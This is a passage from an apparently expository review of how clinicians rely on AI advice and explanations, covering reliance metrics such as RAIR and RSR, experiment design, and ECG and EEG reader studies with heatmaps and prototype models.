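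Some researchers ask participants to predict the model's output from the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues object that this forces people to study the explanation, which they might not do when they are focused on the decision.

### Eight combinations

A doctor whose final answer matches the model's wrong advice may have given up a correct diagnosis, or she may have made the same mistake before she saw the advice. To tell these apart, Schemmer and colleagues have each participant decide alone, then see the advice, then decide again. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The table's names for these combinations come from *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023).

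| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Name | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | Neither ratio |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | Neither ratio |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | RAIR, as a success |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | RAIR, as a failure |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | RSR, as a success |
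| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | RSR, as a failure |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | Neither ratio |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | Neither ratio |

Cabitza and colleagues use "over-reliance" whenever a person abandons their own judgement for the AI's, so their "beneficial over-reliance" means that a doctor corrects a mistake by following the AI. Most other researchers use "over-reliance" only for accepting wrong advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found three competing sets of names across 22 experiments. Twenty of those experiments tested novices.

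Schemmer and colleagues reduce the table to two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often the clinician switched to the right answer when she was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often she kept the right answer when she was initially right and the AI was wrong.

RAIR = (wrong, right, right) / [(wrong, right, right) + (wrong, right, wrong)]

RSR = (right, wrong, right) / [(right, wrong, right) + (right, wrong, wrong)]

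Each bracket stands for the number of cases with that first judgement, advice and final decision. A perfect score is 1 on both.

The ratios leave out the four combinations in which the doctor's first judgement and the model's advice are both right or both wrong. Schemmer and colleagues reason that if a doctor already agrees with the model and keeps her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the model or on herself. Leaving these cases out is sensible for measuring reliance, but an explanation might still change some of those decisions.

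### From reliance to accuracy

Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, and h the share the clinician gets right alone. If their errors are independent, both are right in a share ah of cases. The AI alone is right in a(1 − h), and the clinician alone is right in (1 − a)h. Assume also that cases both get right stay right, and cases both get wrong stay wrong. The accuracy of the final decisions is then

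Accuracy = ah + a(1 − h) × RAIR + (1 − a)h × RSR

Adding an explanation leaves a and h as they were, so it can change accuracy only through the two ratios:

Change in accuracy = a(1 − h) × (change in RAIR) + (1 − a)h × (change in RSR)

Working alone, the doctors in the example are right in 60% of cases, so h = 0.6. With heatmaps, their RAIR rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and their RSR falls from 0.75 to 0.45. If the model is right in 80% of cases, 100 ECGs divide as follows.

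| | ECGs | Final decision right, advice only | Final decision right, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 48 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 32 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 12 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| Both wrong at first | 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 100 | 76.2 | 77.4 |

With the heatmaps, accuracy rises by 1.2 points, but the doctors abandon a right answer for wrong advice in 6.6 cases per 100 instead of 3.0. The heatmaps correct 4.8 errors per 100 cases and cause 3.6 new ones. Patients are worse off despite the higher accuracy if a new error does more than a third more harm than a corrected one, for instance because a patient with a blocked artery is sent home.

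With a model that is right in only 60% of cases, the same doctors fall from 68.4% to 64.8%. The break-even point is where the gain and the loss are equal:

a × 0.4 × 0.15 = (1 − a) × 0.6 × 0.30, which gives a = 0.75

The relevant accuracy is the model's accuracy on the cases where the explanation appears. If a display shows heatmaps only with alarms, that accuracy can be as low as the one in twenty calculated for the Swedish emergency patients, even though the model classifies about 95% of all their ECGs correctly. A heatmap that made doctors more willing to accept those alarms, by as much as in the example, would do far more harm than good.

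The pattern in the example also occurs in practice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only the influential features, but their RSR was somewhere between 1 and 25% lower than that of people who saw no explanation.

Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. A noisy trace may cause both the doctor and the model to make mistakes. If both were wrong in 14 of the 100 cases instead of 8, while a and h stayed the same, the heatmaps would raise accuracy by 2.1 points instead of 1.2. An explanation might also reveal a mistake that the doctor and the model share. If it led the doctor to correct a quarter of the 8 cases that both got wrong, that would add 2 points, more than the whole gain in the table. Neither assumption is needed if a trial reports the counts for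 all eight combinations.

### Following more advice or judging it better

A doctor who cannot tell right advice from wrong will switch to the model's answer equally often in either case. If she switches 40% of the time, her RAIR is 0.4 and her RSR is 0.6, which add up to 1. The amount by which the sum exceeds 1 therefore measures how well she tells right advice from wrong. In the worked example, the heatmaps reduce this amount from 0.35 to 0.20, so they make the doctors worse at telling the two apart. Accuracy rises at a = 0.8 only because the doctors agree more often with a model that is usually right.

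Schoeffer and colleagues show how misleading accuracy can be by comparing two hypothetical explanations for a model that is right 70% of the time. Without an explanation, people follow 50% of the model's advice and make the right decision 50% of the time. Both explanations raise their accuracy to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With the second, they follow 90%, and the 10% they reject is all correct.

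The same check changes how to interpret Schemmer and colleagues' results. They showed 199 people the hotel reviews with either the model's advice alone or the advice plus highlighting on the words that influenced it. Highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR went from 71.9% to 69.5%. Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR without highlighting as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But those people switched to the model's advice 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong, so they were mostly reluctant to switch at all. With highlighting, the figures were 39% and 31%, and the wider gap suggests slightly better judgement.

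In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

Guo and colleagues separate the two problems by calculating the score an ideal decision-maker would get by following the AI as often as the participants did, but on the best possible cases. If the participants score lower, the difference comes from following the AI on the wrong cases. They applied this to an experiment with law-school admission questions, where explanations had not significantly improved performance and the original researchers suspected over-reliance. The participants did follow the AI somewhat too often,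 but this lowered their score only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong cases, which lowering people's trust in the AI would not fix alone.

### Readers, cases and order

An experiment in which 50 doctors each read 20 ECGs yields 1,000 decisions, but they are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. Some doctors respond to heatmaps more than others, and some ECGs have more misleading heatmaps than others. If R readers all read the same C cases, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly

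σ²(readers)/R + σ²(cases)/C + σ²(remainder)/(R × C)

Recruiting more doctors does not change the middle term. This matters most for RSR, which depends on the few cases where the model is wrong. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials, more than half of them medical. The trials had a median of 89 decision-makers and 28 decisions per person. If a model is right 80% of the time, 28 cases would include five or six errors. An estimate of over-reliance from 89 doctors would then depend on five or six ECGs, and one unusually convincing heatmap could change the result.

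Asking for a first judgement also affects behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on their first answer, and that in many real settings nobody writes down a decision before seeing the AI's output. Cabitza and colleagues found that accuracy depended significantly on whether the advice came before or after the reader's own judgement. An experiment can avoid the first judgement by showing randomly chosen groups the case and the advice together, then comparing the groups' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. This comparison measures the explanation's net effect on each kind of case, but it doesn't show which individual decisions changed.

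In another design, doctors see the model's advice and make a decision, then see the explanation and decide again. Comparing the two decisions shows the explanation's effect within a single case, but the doctor also gets a second look at the trace, which could itself change the decision. A comparison group therefore needs the same second look without an explanation.

Explanations seen in earlier cases can also affect later decisions. After ten heatmaps that highlight the ST segment, a doctor may check that segment first even when the next ECG has no heatmap. Her advice-only decisions then improve too, so the experiment understates the effect of the heatmaps. Wang and Baiocchi calculate this bias for trials that mix assisted and unassisted cases. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and regular use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. By their formula, a trial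 that assists a random half of the cases would eventually understate the benefit by 6 percentage points.

Keeping each clinician in one condition avoids the problem but requires more clinicians. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always have the AI, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. This design can show whether the benefit grows or fades with use, and whether people decide worse after losing the AI. Only 51 of the 274 trials examined any effect of repeated use.

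### When a trial finds no effect

A trial can be too small to detect a real effect. Detecting the 1.2-point rise in the worked example, with the usual 80% chance of success, would take about 19,000 decisions per condition, even if every decision were independent. Detecting the fall in RSR from 0.75 to 0.45 would take only roughly 320 decisions per condition, about 40 of them of the relevant kind. A trial of ordinary size could therefore find strong evidence of over-reliance but no significant change in accuracy.

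If the model is right 75% of the time, the gain and the loss cancel exactly, so a study would find no change in accuracy even with an unlimited number of decisions. The six studies that Jackson and colleagues counted as finding no effect of explanations on performance could include cases like this.

Schemmer and colleagues argue that highlighting did not simply make people follow more advice, since RSR would then have fallen significantly. But their test result implies a standard error of about 4 points for the 2.4-point fall, so the data are compatible with anything from a 10-point fall, which would be as large as the rise in RAIR, to a 5-point rise. To show that an explanation makes no difference, researchers have to state in advance the smallest difference that would matter and collect enough data to rule out a difference that large.

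### Doses without an agreed answer

RAIR and RSR require each answer to be right or wrong. In intensive care, two competent doctors may give the same patient different amounts of fluid, and nobody can say which amount was correct. Researchers can still measure how far the advice moved the decision, using the weight of advice, one of the measures that Raees and Papangelis list:

Weight of advice = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

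Suppose a doctor plans to give 500 ml, the model recommends 1,000 ml, and she settles on 700 ml. She moved 200 ml of the 500 ml gap, so the weight is 0.4. If doctors who also see an explanation settle on 800 ml on average, their weight is 0.6, so the explanation added 0.2. The measure is undefined when the first dose equals the advised dose, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. For example, a doctor who moves from 500 to 560 ml after advice to give 520 ml scores 3.

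A higher weight means that the advice had more influence, which is good only if the advised dose was good. Researchers can ask a panel of specialists to mark a range of acceptable doses for each patient, include some recommendations that the panel agrees are dangerous, and calculate the weight separately for safe and unsafe advice. A helpful explanation would raise the weight of safe advice and lower the weight of unsafe advice. Patient records cannot replace the panel in a vignette study, because they show only what happened after the dose the patient received.

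## ECG reading with and without explanations

For decades, ECG machines have printed a suggested diagnosis beside the trace, usually without a reason. Doctors' responses to these printouts show how advice alone affects their decisions, which is the baseline an explanation has to improve on.

### Advice without a reason

In one Swedish region, built-in software reported atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, two disorders of the heart's rhythm, on the ECGs of 988 primary care patients. It was wrong about 89 of them, according to *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (2019). Doctors left 36 of the errors uncorrected, and 12 patients were wrongly given anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. The records cannot show how many of the 36 ECGs the same doctors would have misread without the software, since some may have been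 hard to read.

*The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (Southern and Arnsten, 2009) reports a randomised trial with residents, who are doctors still in specialist training. All of them looked at the same ECG, and some also saw a wrong computer interpretation of it. The wrong interpretation had no effect on how the residents read the ECG, but it did affect what they wanted to do next. Of those who saw it, 30% recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow through a narrowed artery, compared with 10% of the others. Among residents who read the ECG as showing poor blood supply to the heart, the figures were 54% and 25%.

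So two doctors could read the trace the same way and treat the patient differently, presumably because the printout made one of them more confident. The trial used only one ECG, and another might have given a different result. But if the pattern is general, nearly all the experiments on explained ECG advice miss some of the harm that wrong advice does, because they score only the diagnosis.

Wrong advice can also change the reading. Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, gave 100 ECGs to 30 junior doctors, half of them training in cardiology and half in other specialties. The doctors read the ECGs with no suggestion, with one suggested diagnosis, and with a list of four. Half of the single suggestions were deliberately wrong. Right suggestions raised accuracy, and wrong ones lowered it substantially. The doctors saw the same traces more than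 once, so practice might explain part of the rise, but not the fall. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, so asking how sure they felt would not have identified the readings that wrong suggestions had made worse.

Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, analysed 9,000 ECG readings collected with the same design. Thirty doctors each reading 100 ECGs three times would produce exactly 9,000 readings, so the two papers probably describe the same experiment and should count as one piece of evidence.

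Newer models are often more accurate than the doctors who use them. In *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested MyoECG, a deep learning model for detecting heart muscle disease. Six cardiologists read 403 ECGs without the model. A month later they read them again, in a new order, with the model's probability and yes-or-no answer on the screen. Across 2,418 pairs of decisions, 317 went from wrong to right and 100 from right to wrong. Average accuracy rose from 64.6% to about 73.6%.

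The cardiologists corrected 37% of their original mistakes and changed 6% of their originally correct answers to wrong ones. Not all of those changes came from the model, because people who read the same ECG a month apart do not always give the same answer. No comparison group reread the ECGs without help.

MyoECG alone was right 82.9% of the time, so the cardiologists would have scored higher by copying it. They were wrong more often than right when they rejected its output. On these ECGs, almost any explanation that made them more willing to accept the output would have appeared to help. But 65% of the ECGs came from patients with the disease. In two large American hospital databases, where 0.9% and 2.4% of patients had it, only 5% and 11% of the model's positive outputs were right. An explanation that made doctors accept more of those outputs would mostly send people without the disease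 for heart scans. Ding and colleagues computed SmoothGrad heatmaps to examine the model but did not show them to the cardiologists.

### The Siena experiment

Cabitza and colleagues believed their study was the first to separate the effect of an AI's classification from the effect of its explanation. They recruited 44 doctors (25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists) through the medical school in Siena and showed them 20 ECGs in an online questionnaire. The simulated AI gave the right diagnosis for 14 of the 20.

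A cardiologist wrote the explanations, but the readers believed that the AI had produced them. For an ECG labelled as atrial fibrillation, the explanation cited missing P waves and irregularly spaced QRS complexes. The researchers made 40% of the explanations wrong or not fully relevant to the case. A companion paper, *Painting the Black Box White* (2023), reports that all five explanations for simple ECGs were sound, compared with five of nine for ECGs of medium difficulty and two of six for hard ones. Only six diagnoses were wrong, so at least two of the eight faulty explanations accompanied correct diagnoses.

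None of this text explained a real model's output, so it could not be faithful or unfaithful to one. The experiment shows how readers respond to a plausible medical argument. A heatmap could not make this kind of argument, because shading can mark where a P wave should be but cannot indicate that it is missing.

The researchers randomly split the readers into groups of 21 and 23. Readers in the group of 21 first wrote down their own diagnosis, then could revise it after seeing the AI's diagnosis and again after seeing the explanation. Readers in the group of 23 saw the AI's diagnosis together with the trace before giving their own, which they could revise after reading the explanation.

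| Group and stage | Residents | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Own reading first: no AI | 45% | 66% |
| Own reading first: after the advice | 63% | 68% |
| Own reading first: after the explanation | 67% | 69% |
| Advice from the start: before the explanation | 83% | 82% |
| Advice from the start: after the explanation | 82% | 82% |

The margins of error are 3 to 5 percentage points, except for the unaided residents, whose margin is 8. Residents who read first gained 18 points from the advice and 4 from the explanation. Across both groups, the effect of explanations on accuracy was not statistically significant.

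Among readers who made their own diagnosis first, the explanation did change reliance on the AI. It raised RAIR (how often they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one) and lowered RSR (how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong). Cabitza and colleagues report both changes as significant and describe the fall in RSR as an increase in automation bias.

The formula from the previous section, which assumes that readers' errors and the AI's are independent, shows how that can happen with so little change in accuracy. For specialists who are right 66% of the time, with an AI that is right 70% of the time, a change in RAIR has a weight of 0.24 and a change in RSR a weight of 0.20. If the explanation raised their RAIR from 0.25 to 0.46 and lowered their RSR from 0.80 to 0.60, their accuracy would go from 68% to 69%, as it did in Siena, but they would give up a right answer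 twice as often when the AI was wrong. For residents the weights are 0.39 and 0.14, because residents have more mistakes to correct and fewer right answers to lose. Changes of the same size would raise their accuracy by about 5 points, close to the 4 they gained. These RAIR and RSR values are invented, but they fit the accuracy figures.

### Explanations that always came last

The Siena result on automation bias is the most direct evidence that explaining ECG advice can make doctors more likely to accept it when it is wrong. The evidence is weaker than it looks, mainly because readers always saw the explanation on a separate page after they had answered. No comparison group got a second look without an explanation, so some of the change may have come from having another chance to accept the advice.

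The sample is also small. The 21 readers got wrong advice on six ECGs, which gives 126 decisions, but only those in which the reader was right at first count towards RSR. If readers were right at first in half of them, the result comes from about 60 decisions on six ECGs.

Readers who had the advice from the start gave no unaided diagnosis, so their RAIR and RSR can't be calculated. Their accuracy of 82%, or 16.4 right answers out of 20, is the strangest result in the study. The advice was right 14 times, so a reader who accepted all of the right advice still had to overrule the AI and find the correct diagnosis on 2.4 of the other six ECGs. That is 40%, hardly worse than the 45% that the other group's residents managed without AI. These readers must have accepted nearly all of the right advice and lost almost no accuracy to the wrong advice. In contrast, the accuracy of Novotny and colleagues'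 doctors fell substantially when the suggestion was wrong.

Cabitza and colleagues suggest that people who have committed to a diagnosis tend to defend it, while people who see the AI's answer first treat it as a claim to test. That could be right, but a chance difference between the groups could also have contributed, because the study measured unaided skill in only one of them. Many responses may also be missing. The researchers collected 1,352, whereas a full set of diagnoses would come to 2,180 (three per ECG from 21 readers and two per ECG from 23), though they may have counted responses in some other way. Anyone who gave up early would have answered mostly the first five ECGs, which all had correct advice and sound explanations to avoid putting readers off the AI.

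Cabitza and colleagues say the AI changed about 3 in 20 diagnoses and that just under half of those changes led to a mistake. If so, the net gain should be around 1 or 2 points, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where residents gained 18 points from advice.

The advice-first group provides almost no evidence about the effect of explanations, because the readers had studied the trace and the AI's diagnosis together and settled on an answer before the explanation appeared. In a commercial display, the shading is on the screen when the doctor first looks. An explanation may have a larger effect, good or bad, while the doctor is still deciding.

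### The "white-box paradox"

Cabitza and colleagues describe their findings as a "white-box paradox", meaning that an explanation has no effect or does harm. This definition is broader than the narrower sense of the term, in which people trust wrong advice because its explanation is persuasive. It also combines two results with different practical consequences, since a hospital could reasonably tolerate a useless heatmap but not a harmful one.

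At most, the ECG data show that explanations had no effect on accuracy. The evidence for the harmful half of the paradox comes mostly from a second experiment in the same paper, in which 12 radiologists read 240 knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half of the AI's diagnoses came with a Grad-CAM heatmap, shown without the separate revision step used in the ECG experiment. When the radiologists read the scan before seeing the advice, the less experienced ones were right 77% of the time with no help, 84% with advice alone and 73% with advice and a heatmap. The more experienced ones' accuracy fell from 85% with advice alone to 80% with a heatmap. When the advice came first, accuracy was only 1 or 2 points higher with heatmaps than without.

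The less experienced group had only four radiologists, and no comparison between individual conditions was statistically significant. But the heatmaps lowered RSR here too, so this sign of automation bias appeared with two kinds of explanation and two kinds of recording.

The companion paper reports changes in trust that might help explain why readers become less careful. The Siena doctors rated their trust in AI tools for ECG reading before and after the experiment. The residents' trust rose significantly, although the AI had misdiagnosed 30% of the ECGs and given poor explanations for 40% of them. The specialists' trust did not rise significantly. Because every reader saw explanations, the advice itself or the five good cases at the start may have contributed as much to the rise as the explanations did.

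Readers also rated how comprehensible, appropriate (meaning relevant and correct) and useful each explanation was. Correlations between these ratings ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. An explanation can be clear but wrong, so readers who checked the explanations against the trace should sometimes have rated one high for comprehensibility and low for appropriateness. The high correlations suggest that such split ratings were uncommon and that readers mostly formed one overall impression of each explanation.

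### Marks on the trace

The Siena explanations were written, whereas most explanations of ECG models are heatmaps. In *Tell Me or Show Me?*, Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) tested coloured marks, which are closer to a heatmap, alongside written diagnoses. Each of 23 physicians at the University Hospital Würzburg diagnosed nine ECGs, three with no help, three with the relevant segments marked in colour, and three with a written diagnosis. The physicians had an average of 3.9 years' experience and believed that a "very good but not perfect" algorithm had produced the marks and the diagnoses. In fact the researchers had prepared both, and both were always right. An eye tracker recorded where the physicians looked.

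| | ECG alone | Segments marked | Diagnosis written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| Share of viewing time on the relevant segments | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Feeling of autonomy (1 to 5) | 3.48 | 2.89 | 3.20 |

The accuracy figures come from 21 of the physicians. The only statistically significant difference in accuracy was between the bare ECG and the written diagnosis. The marks raised the share of time physicians spent looking at the relevant segments by more than half, but physicians who looked longer at those segments were no more accurate than the rest in any of the three conditions.

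This was a best case for heatmaps in one respect, because a person who knew the answer had made sure that the marks covered the right segments. No computed heatmap is that dependable. Arends and colleagues found that heatmaps for the same ECG and diagnosis changed between retrained copies of one network. If marks checked in this way help little, computed heatmaps should help even less.

The experiment was too small to show that perfect marks have little effect, though. Each physician read only three ECGs per condition, so one diagnosis made up a third of their score. The reported p-value for the 10-point difference implies a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so the true effect of the marks could be anywhere from a 6-point loss to a 25-point gain.

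The study also had no condition that paired the marks with a suggested diagnosis they could explain, so it tests only whether marking the right place on the ECG helps a doctor read it without advice.

The study did not test the written diagnosis together with marks on the ECG, which might have been the most interesting combination. Physicians who were given a correct diagnosis still lost a fifth of the available points. Grundgeiger and colleagues think that some could not find the features that supported the diagnosis and therefore did not believe it. If so, marks would have shown them the evidence, and accuracy might have gone above 80%. This is a good argument for using explanations to reduce under-reliance on correct advice, the only kind the study gave.

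The support was always correct, so the study could not detect over-reliance. The 24-point advantage of the written diagnosis therefore measures how much a correct diagnosis can influence physicians. Novotny and colleagues' results suggest that an incorrect diagnosis would also have influenced them.

Of the 23 physicians, 14 liked the diagnosis best, and the other nine split almost evenly between the marks and the bare trace. Many called the marks distracting and hard to ignore. Some felt the marks biased them towards the coloured segments or disrupted their usual routine for reading an ECG. The physicians felt least autonomous with the marks, significantly less so than with the bare ECG. A few, however, liked the marks because they could judge quickly and still reach their own conclusion. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest showing support only on request, so that doctors can finish their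 own reading first.

### Ratings of real heatmaps

The experiments in Siena and Würzburg used explanations that people had written or drawn. Two groups have shown doctors heatmaps from actual ECG models, but they collected opinions about the maps without testing whether the maps changed decisions.

Riek, Gokhale and colleagues (2024) studied an emergency diagnosis in *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification*. Three clinicians looked at 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain and judged how likely each patient was to have a fully blocked artery. They then saw a heatmap from a model trained to detect such blockages and rated the map's clinical relevance, its helpfulness, and their confidence in the model's prediction on a scale from −3 to +3.

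The average was 0.96 for relevance and 0.66 for helpfulness, which the researchers describe as slightly relevant and slightly helpful. Confidence in the model's predictions was higher, at 1.71. The clinicians had already read each trace, so they could have judged the prediction by whether it matched their own reading and made little use of the map. They were about as accurate as the model (an AUROC of 0.855 against 0.872) and would often have agreed with it.

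Riek and colleagues also noticed that the maps often emphasised leads I and aVL, even when other leads showed obvious ST changes. They attribute this mismatch to the network's design, which mixes the 12 leads together as it processes them. In some patients, though, the model could be picking up a valid sign. When the lower wall of the heart loses its blood supply, the ST segment often falls in lead aVL, mirroring the rise in other leads. For the 61-year-old woman with raised ST segments in leads II, III and aVF, a map that highlighted aVL might reflect a poor explanation method, a badly designed network or a network that had detected this sign, and the doctor on duty could not tell which.

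Riek and colleagues could have asked the clinicians again, after showing them each heatmap, how likely a blockage was. The answers would have shown whether the heatmaps changed anyone's estimate, and in which direction.

Storås and colleagues got a worse response to their Grad-CAM heatmaps. Their model predicted a patient's sex from the ECG, which doctors do not normally try to do, so the doctors had no familiar sign to look for in the coloured areas. The researchers concluded that this kind of explanation gave doctors no meaningful information and was not useful in the clinic. The difference between the two sets of ratings would make sense if doctors value a heatmap mainly when they can compare it with their own reading.

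### A trial with an advice-only group

The ECG literature lacks an experiment in which doctors see a real model's output, with or without a real heatmap, when they make a decision. Bauer and colleagues (2025) registered one, *Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection*. They planned to recruit about 130 physicians and medical students and run the study from 8 October to 10 December 2025. The registry entry, dated 6 October 2025, lists no results.

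In the planned design, all participants first diagnose a set of ECGs without AI. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to one of two groups, and both groups diagnose further ECGs. One group sees the model's predicted probability of a heart attack, and the other sees that probability with a Grad-CAM heatmap. Practice or tiredness in the second round would affect both groups equally, so the difference between them gives the effect of the heatmap, which the Siena design could not isolate.

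The trial will also record how long participants take and whether they would order more tests or consult a colleague. These outcomes could reveal an effect even if diagnostic accuracy doesn't change, since the residents in Southern and Arnsten's study changed their treatment without changing their reading.

One of the main outcomes, "alignment with AI advice", is the distance between the model's probability and the participant's estimate. A heatmap that pulled participants towards every output would score well on this measure, so the researchers would have to report it separately for right and wrong outputs. RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated, because participants do not diagnose the same ECGs before seeing the advice.

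The trial may also be too small. It plans for about 50 people in each group, and the registration leaves the smallest detectable effect blank. If each person read 20 ECGs with the AI, each group would make 1,000 decisions. Even if those decisions were all independent, the trial could reliably detect only differences in accuracy of about 5 or 6 percentage points or more, though using the first round to adjust for each person's skill should lower that threshold a little. The explanations in Siena added only 4 points for residents and 1 for specialists.

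The choice of Grad-CAM limits what a negative result would mean. Grad-CAM did badly in the faithfulness tests on ECG models, so if its highlights don't help participants, a better method might still do so. A positive result would show that participants benefited from the maps, but the benefit would be harder to explain because the maps may not show what the model used.

The task may be too simple, because participants have to choose between "heart attack" and "normal". In an emergency department, many false alarms come from patients whose ECGs are abnormal for another reason, such as inflammation around the heart. With only two possible answers, the trial is unlikely to include such patients.

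## EEG and sleep recordings

No published ECG experiment has yet given doctors a real model's advice both with and without its explanation. Sleep researchers have run two experiments of this kind, and a third study tested an interpretable model on EEGs from intensive care. Frequent disagreement among experts about the right answer complicated all three studies.

### Six patterns with blurred borders

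Intensive care doctors use continuous EEG to look for seizures and seizure-like patterns that may also injure the brain. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) sort these recordings into six classes in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*. Periodic discharges are brief waves that recur at nearly regular intervals, and rhythmic delta activity is a run of uniform slow waves. Each can be lateralized (on one side of the brain) or generalized (on both), which makes four classes, known as LPD, GPD, LRDA and GRDA. The other two classes are seizures and "other", which includes normal recordings.

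The "continuum" in the paper's title refers to the hypothesis that these patterns and seizures lie on a spectrum. Lateralized discharges that occur twice a second are more harmful than those that occur once a second, and they tend to look more like a seizure. The recording shows no exact point where the pattern becomes a seizure.

Experts often disagree about how to classify EEG recordings. For Barnett and colleagues' data, 124 raters labelled 50,697 samples from 2,711 patients. Two raters chose the same class 52% of the time, and their kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* cites a kappa of 0.34 for seizures in large datasets. Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists*,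 report much higher agreement on seizures, 97% across 1,528 recordings of 20 minutes. But most such recordings presumably contain no seizure, so two readers can agree on nearly all of them by answering "no".

Barnett and colleagues treat the experts' majority vote as the right answer. The average expert agreed with the majority 65% of the time, so a reader who scores 65% on these recordings may be doing as well as a typical expert. A model trained on the votes also learns these experts' habits, which another group of experts might not share. Its advice can raise readers' scores partly by teaching them those habits.

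### How the prototype model reaches an answer

ProtoPMed-EEG, Barnett and colleagues' model, is a prototype model of the kind described earlier. It splits a 50-second sample into five pieces, and a neural network turns each piece into 255 numbers, giving a list z of 1,275 numbers.

The model compares z with 45 prototypes, each of which is a real recording that at least 20 experts labelled. Thirty prototypes represent a single class, five for each, and the other 15 represent the borderline between each pair of classes. The preprint, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), gives the similarity between the sample and prototype pⱼ as

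sⱼ = 64 × (z · pⱼ) / (‖z‖ ‖pⱼ‖)

The similarity between the two lists is 64 times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 64 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each prototype also has a weight for each class. The weight starts at +1 for the prototype's own class (or both of its classes) and −1 for the rest, and training then adjusts it. The score for a class is the sum of the similarities, each multiplied by its weight for that class. A last step converts the six scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

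The full display shows the three closest prototypes, how the experts voted on each, and how much each one added to the score. In one published example, the similarities (apparently rescaled so that 1 is the maximum) are 0.911, 0.900 and 0.760. Multiplying them by the prototypes' weights gives contributions of 0.392, 0.334 and 0.417, so the least similar prototype added the most. The display also has a map of all the recordings. Duke University's announcement of the study, *AI Helps Medical Professionals Read Confusing EEGs to Save Lives* (Kingery, 2024), compares the map to a starfish with an arm for each pattern.

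Barnett and colleagues say the explanations are perfectly faithful because the model computes its output this way. That is true of the weights and sums, but they acknowledge that a clinician has to guess how much the height or spacing of the waves affected the similarity.

The model lost no accuracy, unlike the readable ECG models described earlier, possibly because only its last steps were made readable. Its average AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for the black-box model that supplied most of its network. It was weakest on seizures. On average, only 31% of the ten test recordings it placed closest to a seizure were also seizures, compared with 87% for GPD. Seizures are the most important pattern for a doctor to catch, but they were rare in the data, which makes close matches harder to find.

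### Eight readers and 100 samples

Eight people completed the user study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties. None was an EEG expert. Each classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI and once without. The researchers randomised which came first. They drew samples from all six classes and chose ones on which the experts largely agreed. This made the scores more meaningful but left out the ambiguous recordings that are hardest to read.

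| Reader | First stage | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without AI | 41% | 80% | 39 |
| 2 | Without AI | 40% | 64% | 24 |
| 3 | Without AI | 47% | 65% | 18 |
| 4 | With AI | 48% | 82% | 34 |
| 5 | Without AI | 48% | 75% | 27 |
| 6 | With AI | 44% | 59% | 15 |
| 7 | With AI | 56% | 67% | 11 |
| 8 | Without AI | 52% | 79% | 27 |
| Mean | | 47% | 71% | 24 |

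Practice explains little of the gain. On average, readers who started without the AI scored 27 points higher with it than without it, and those who started with it scored 20 points higher. If practice helped everyone equally in the second stage, it added about 3.5 points and the AI added about 23.5. With the AI, readers recognised 65% of seizures instead of 45%, and they mistook GPD for a seizure 10% of the time instead of 22%.

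The study had no advice-only condition, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the explanation. Readers saw a simplified version of the full display, with one prototype next to the patient's EEG and a bar chart of the six probabilities. The bar chart is advice, and readers could have improved by choosing the answer with the tallest bar without looking at the prototype. One reader said the probabilities were useful. Another thought the AI was worst at finding a comparable EEG.

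Kingery reports that the readers also did better than people who used a black-box model in a previous study. That comparison can't replace an advice-only group, because any difference between the two studies' readers or recordings would also affect the result.

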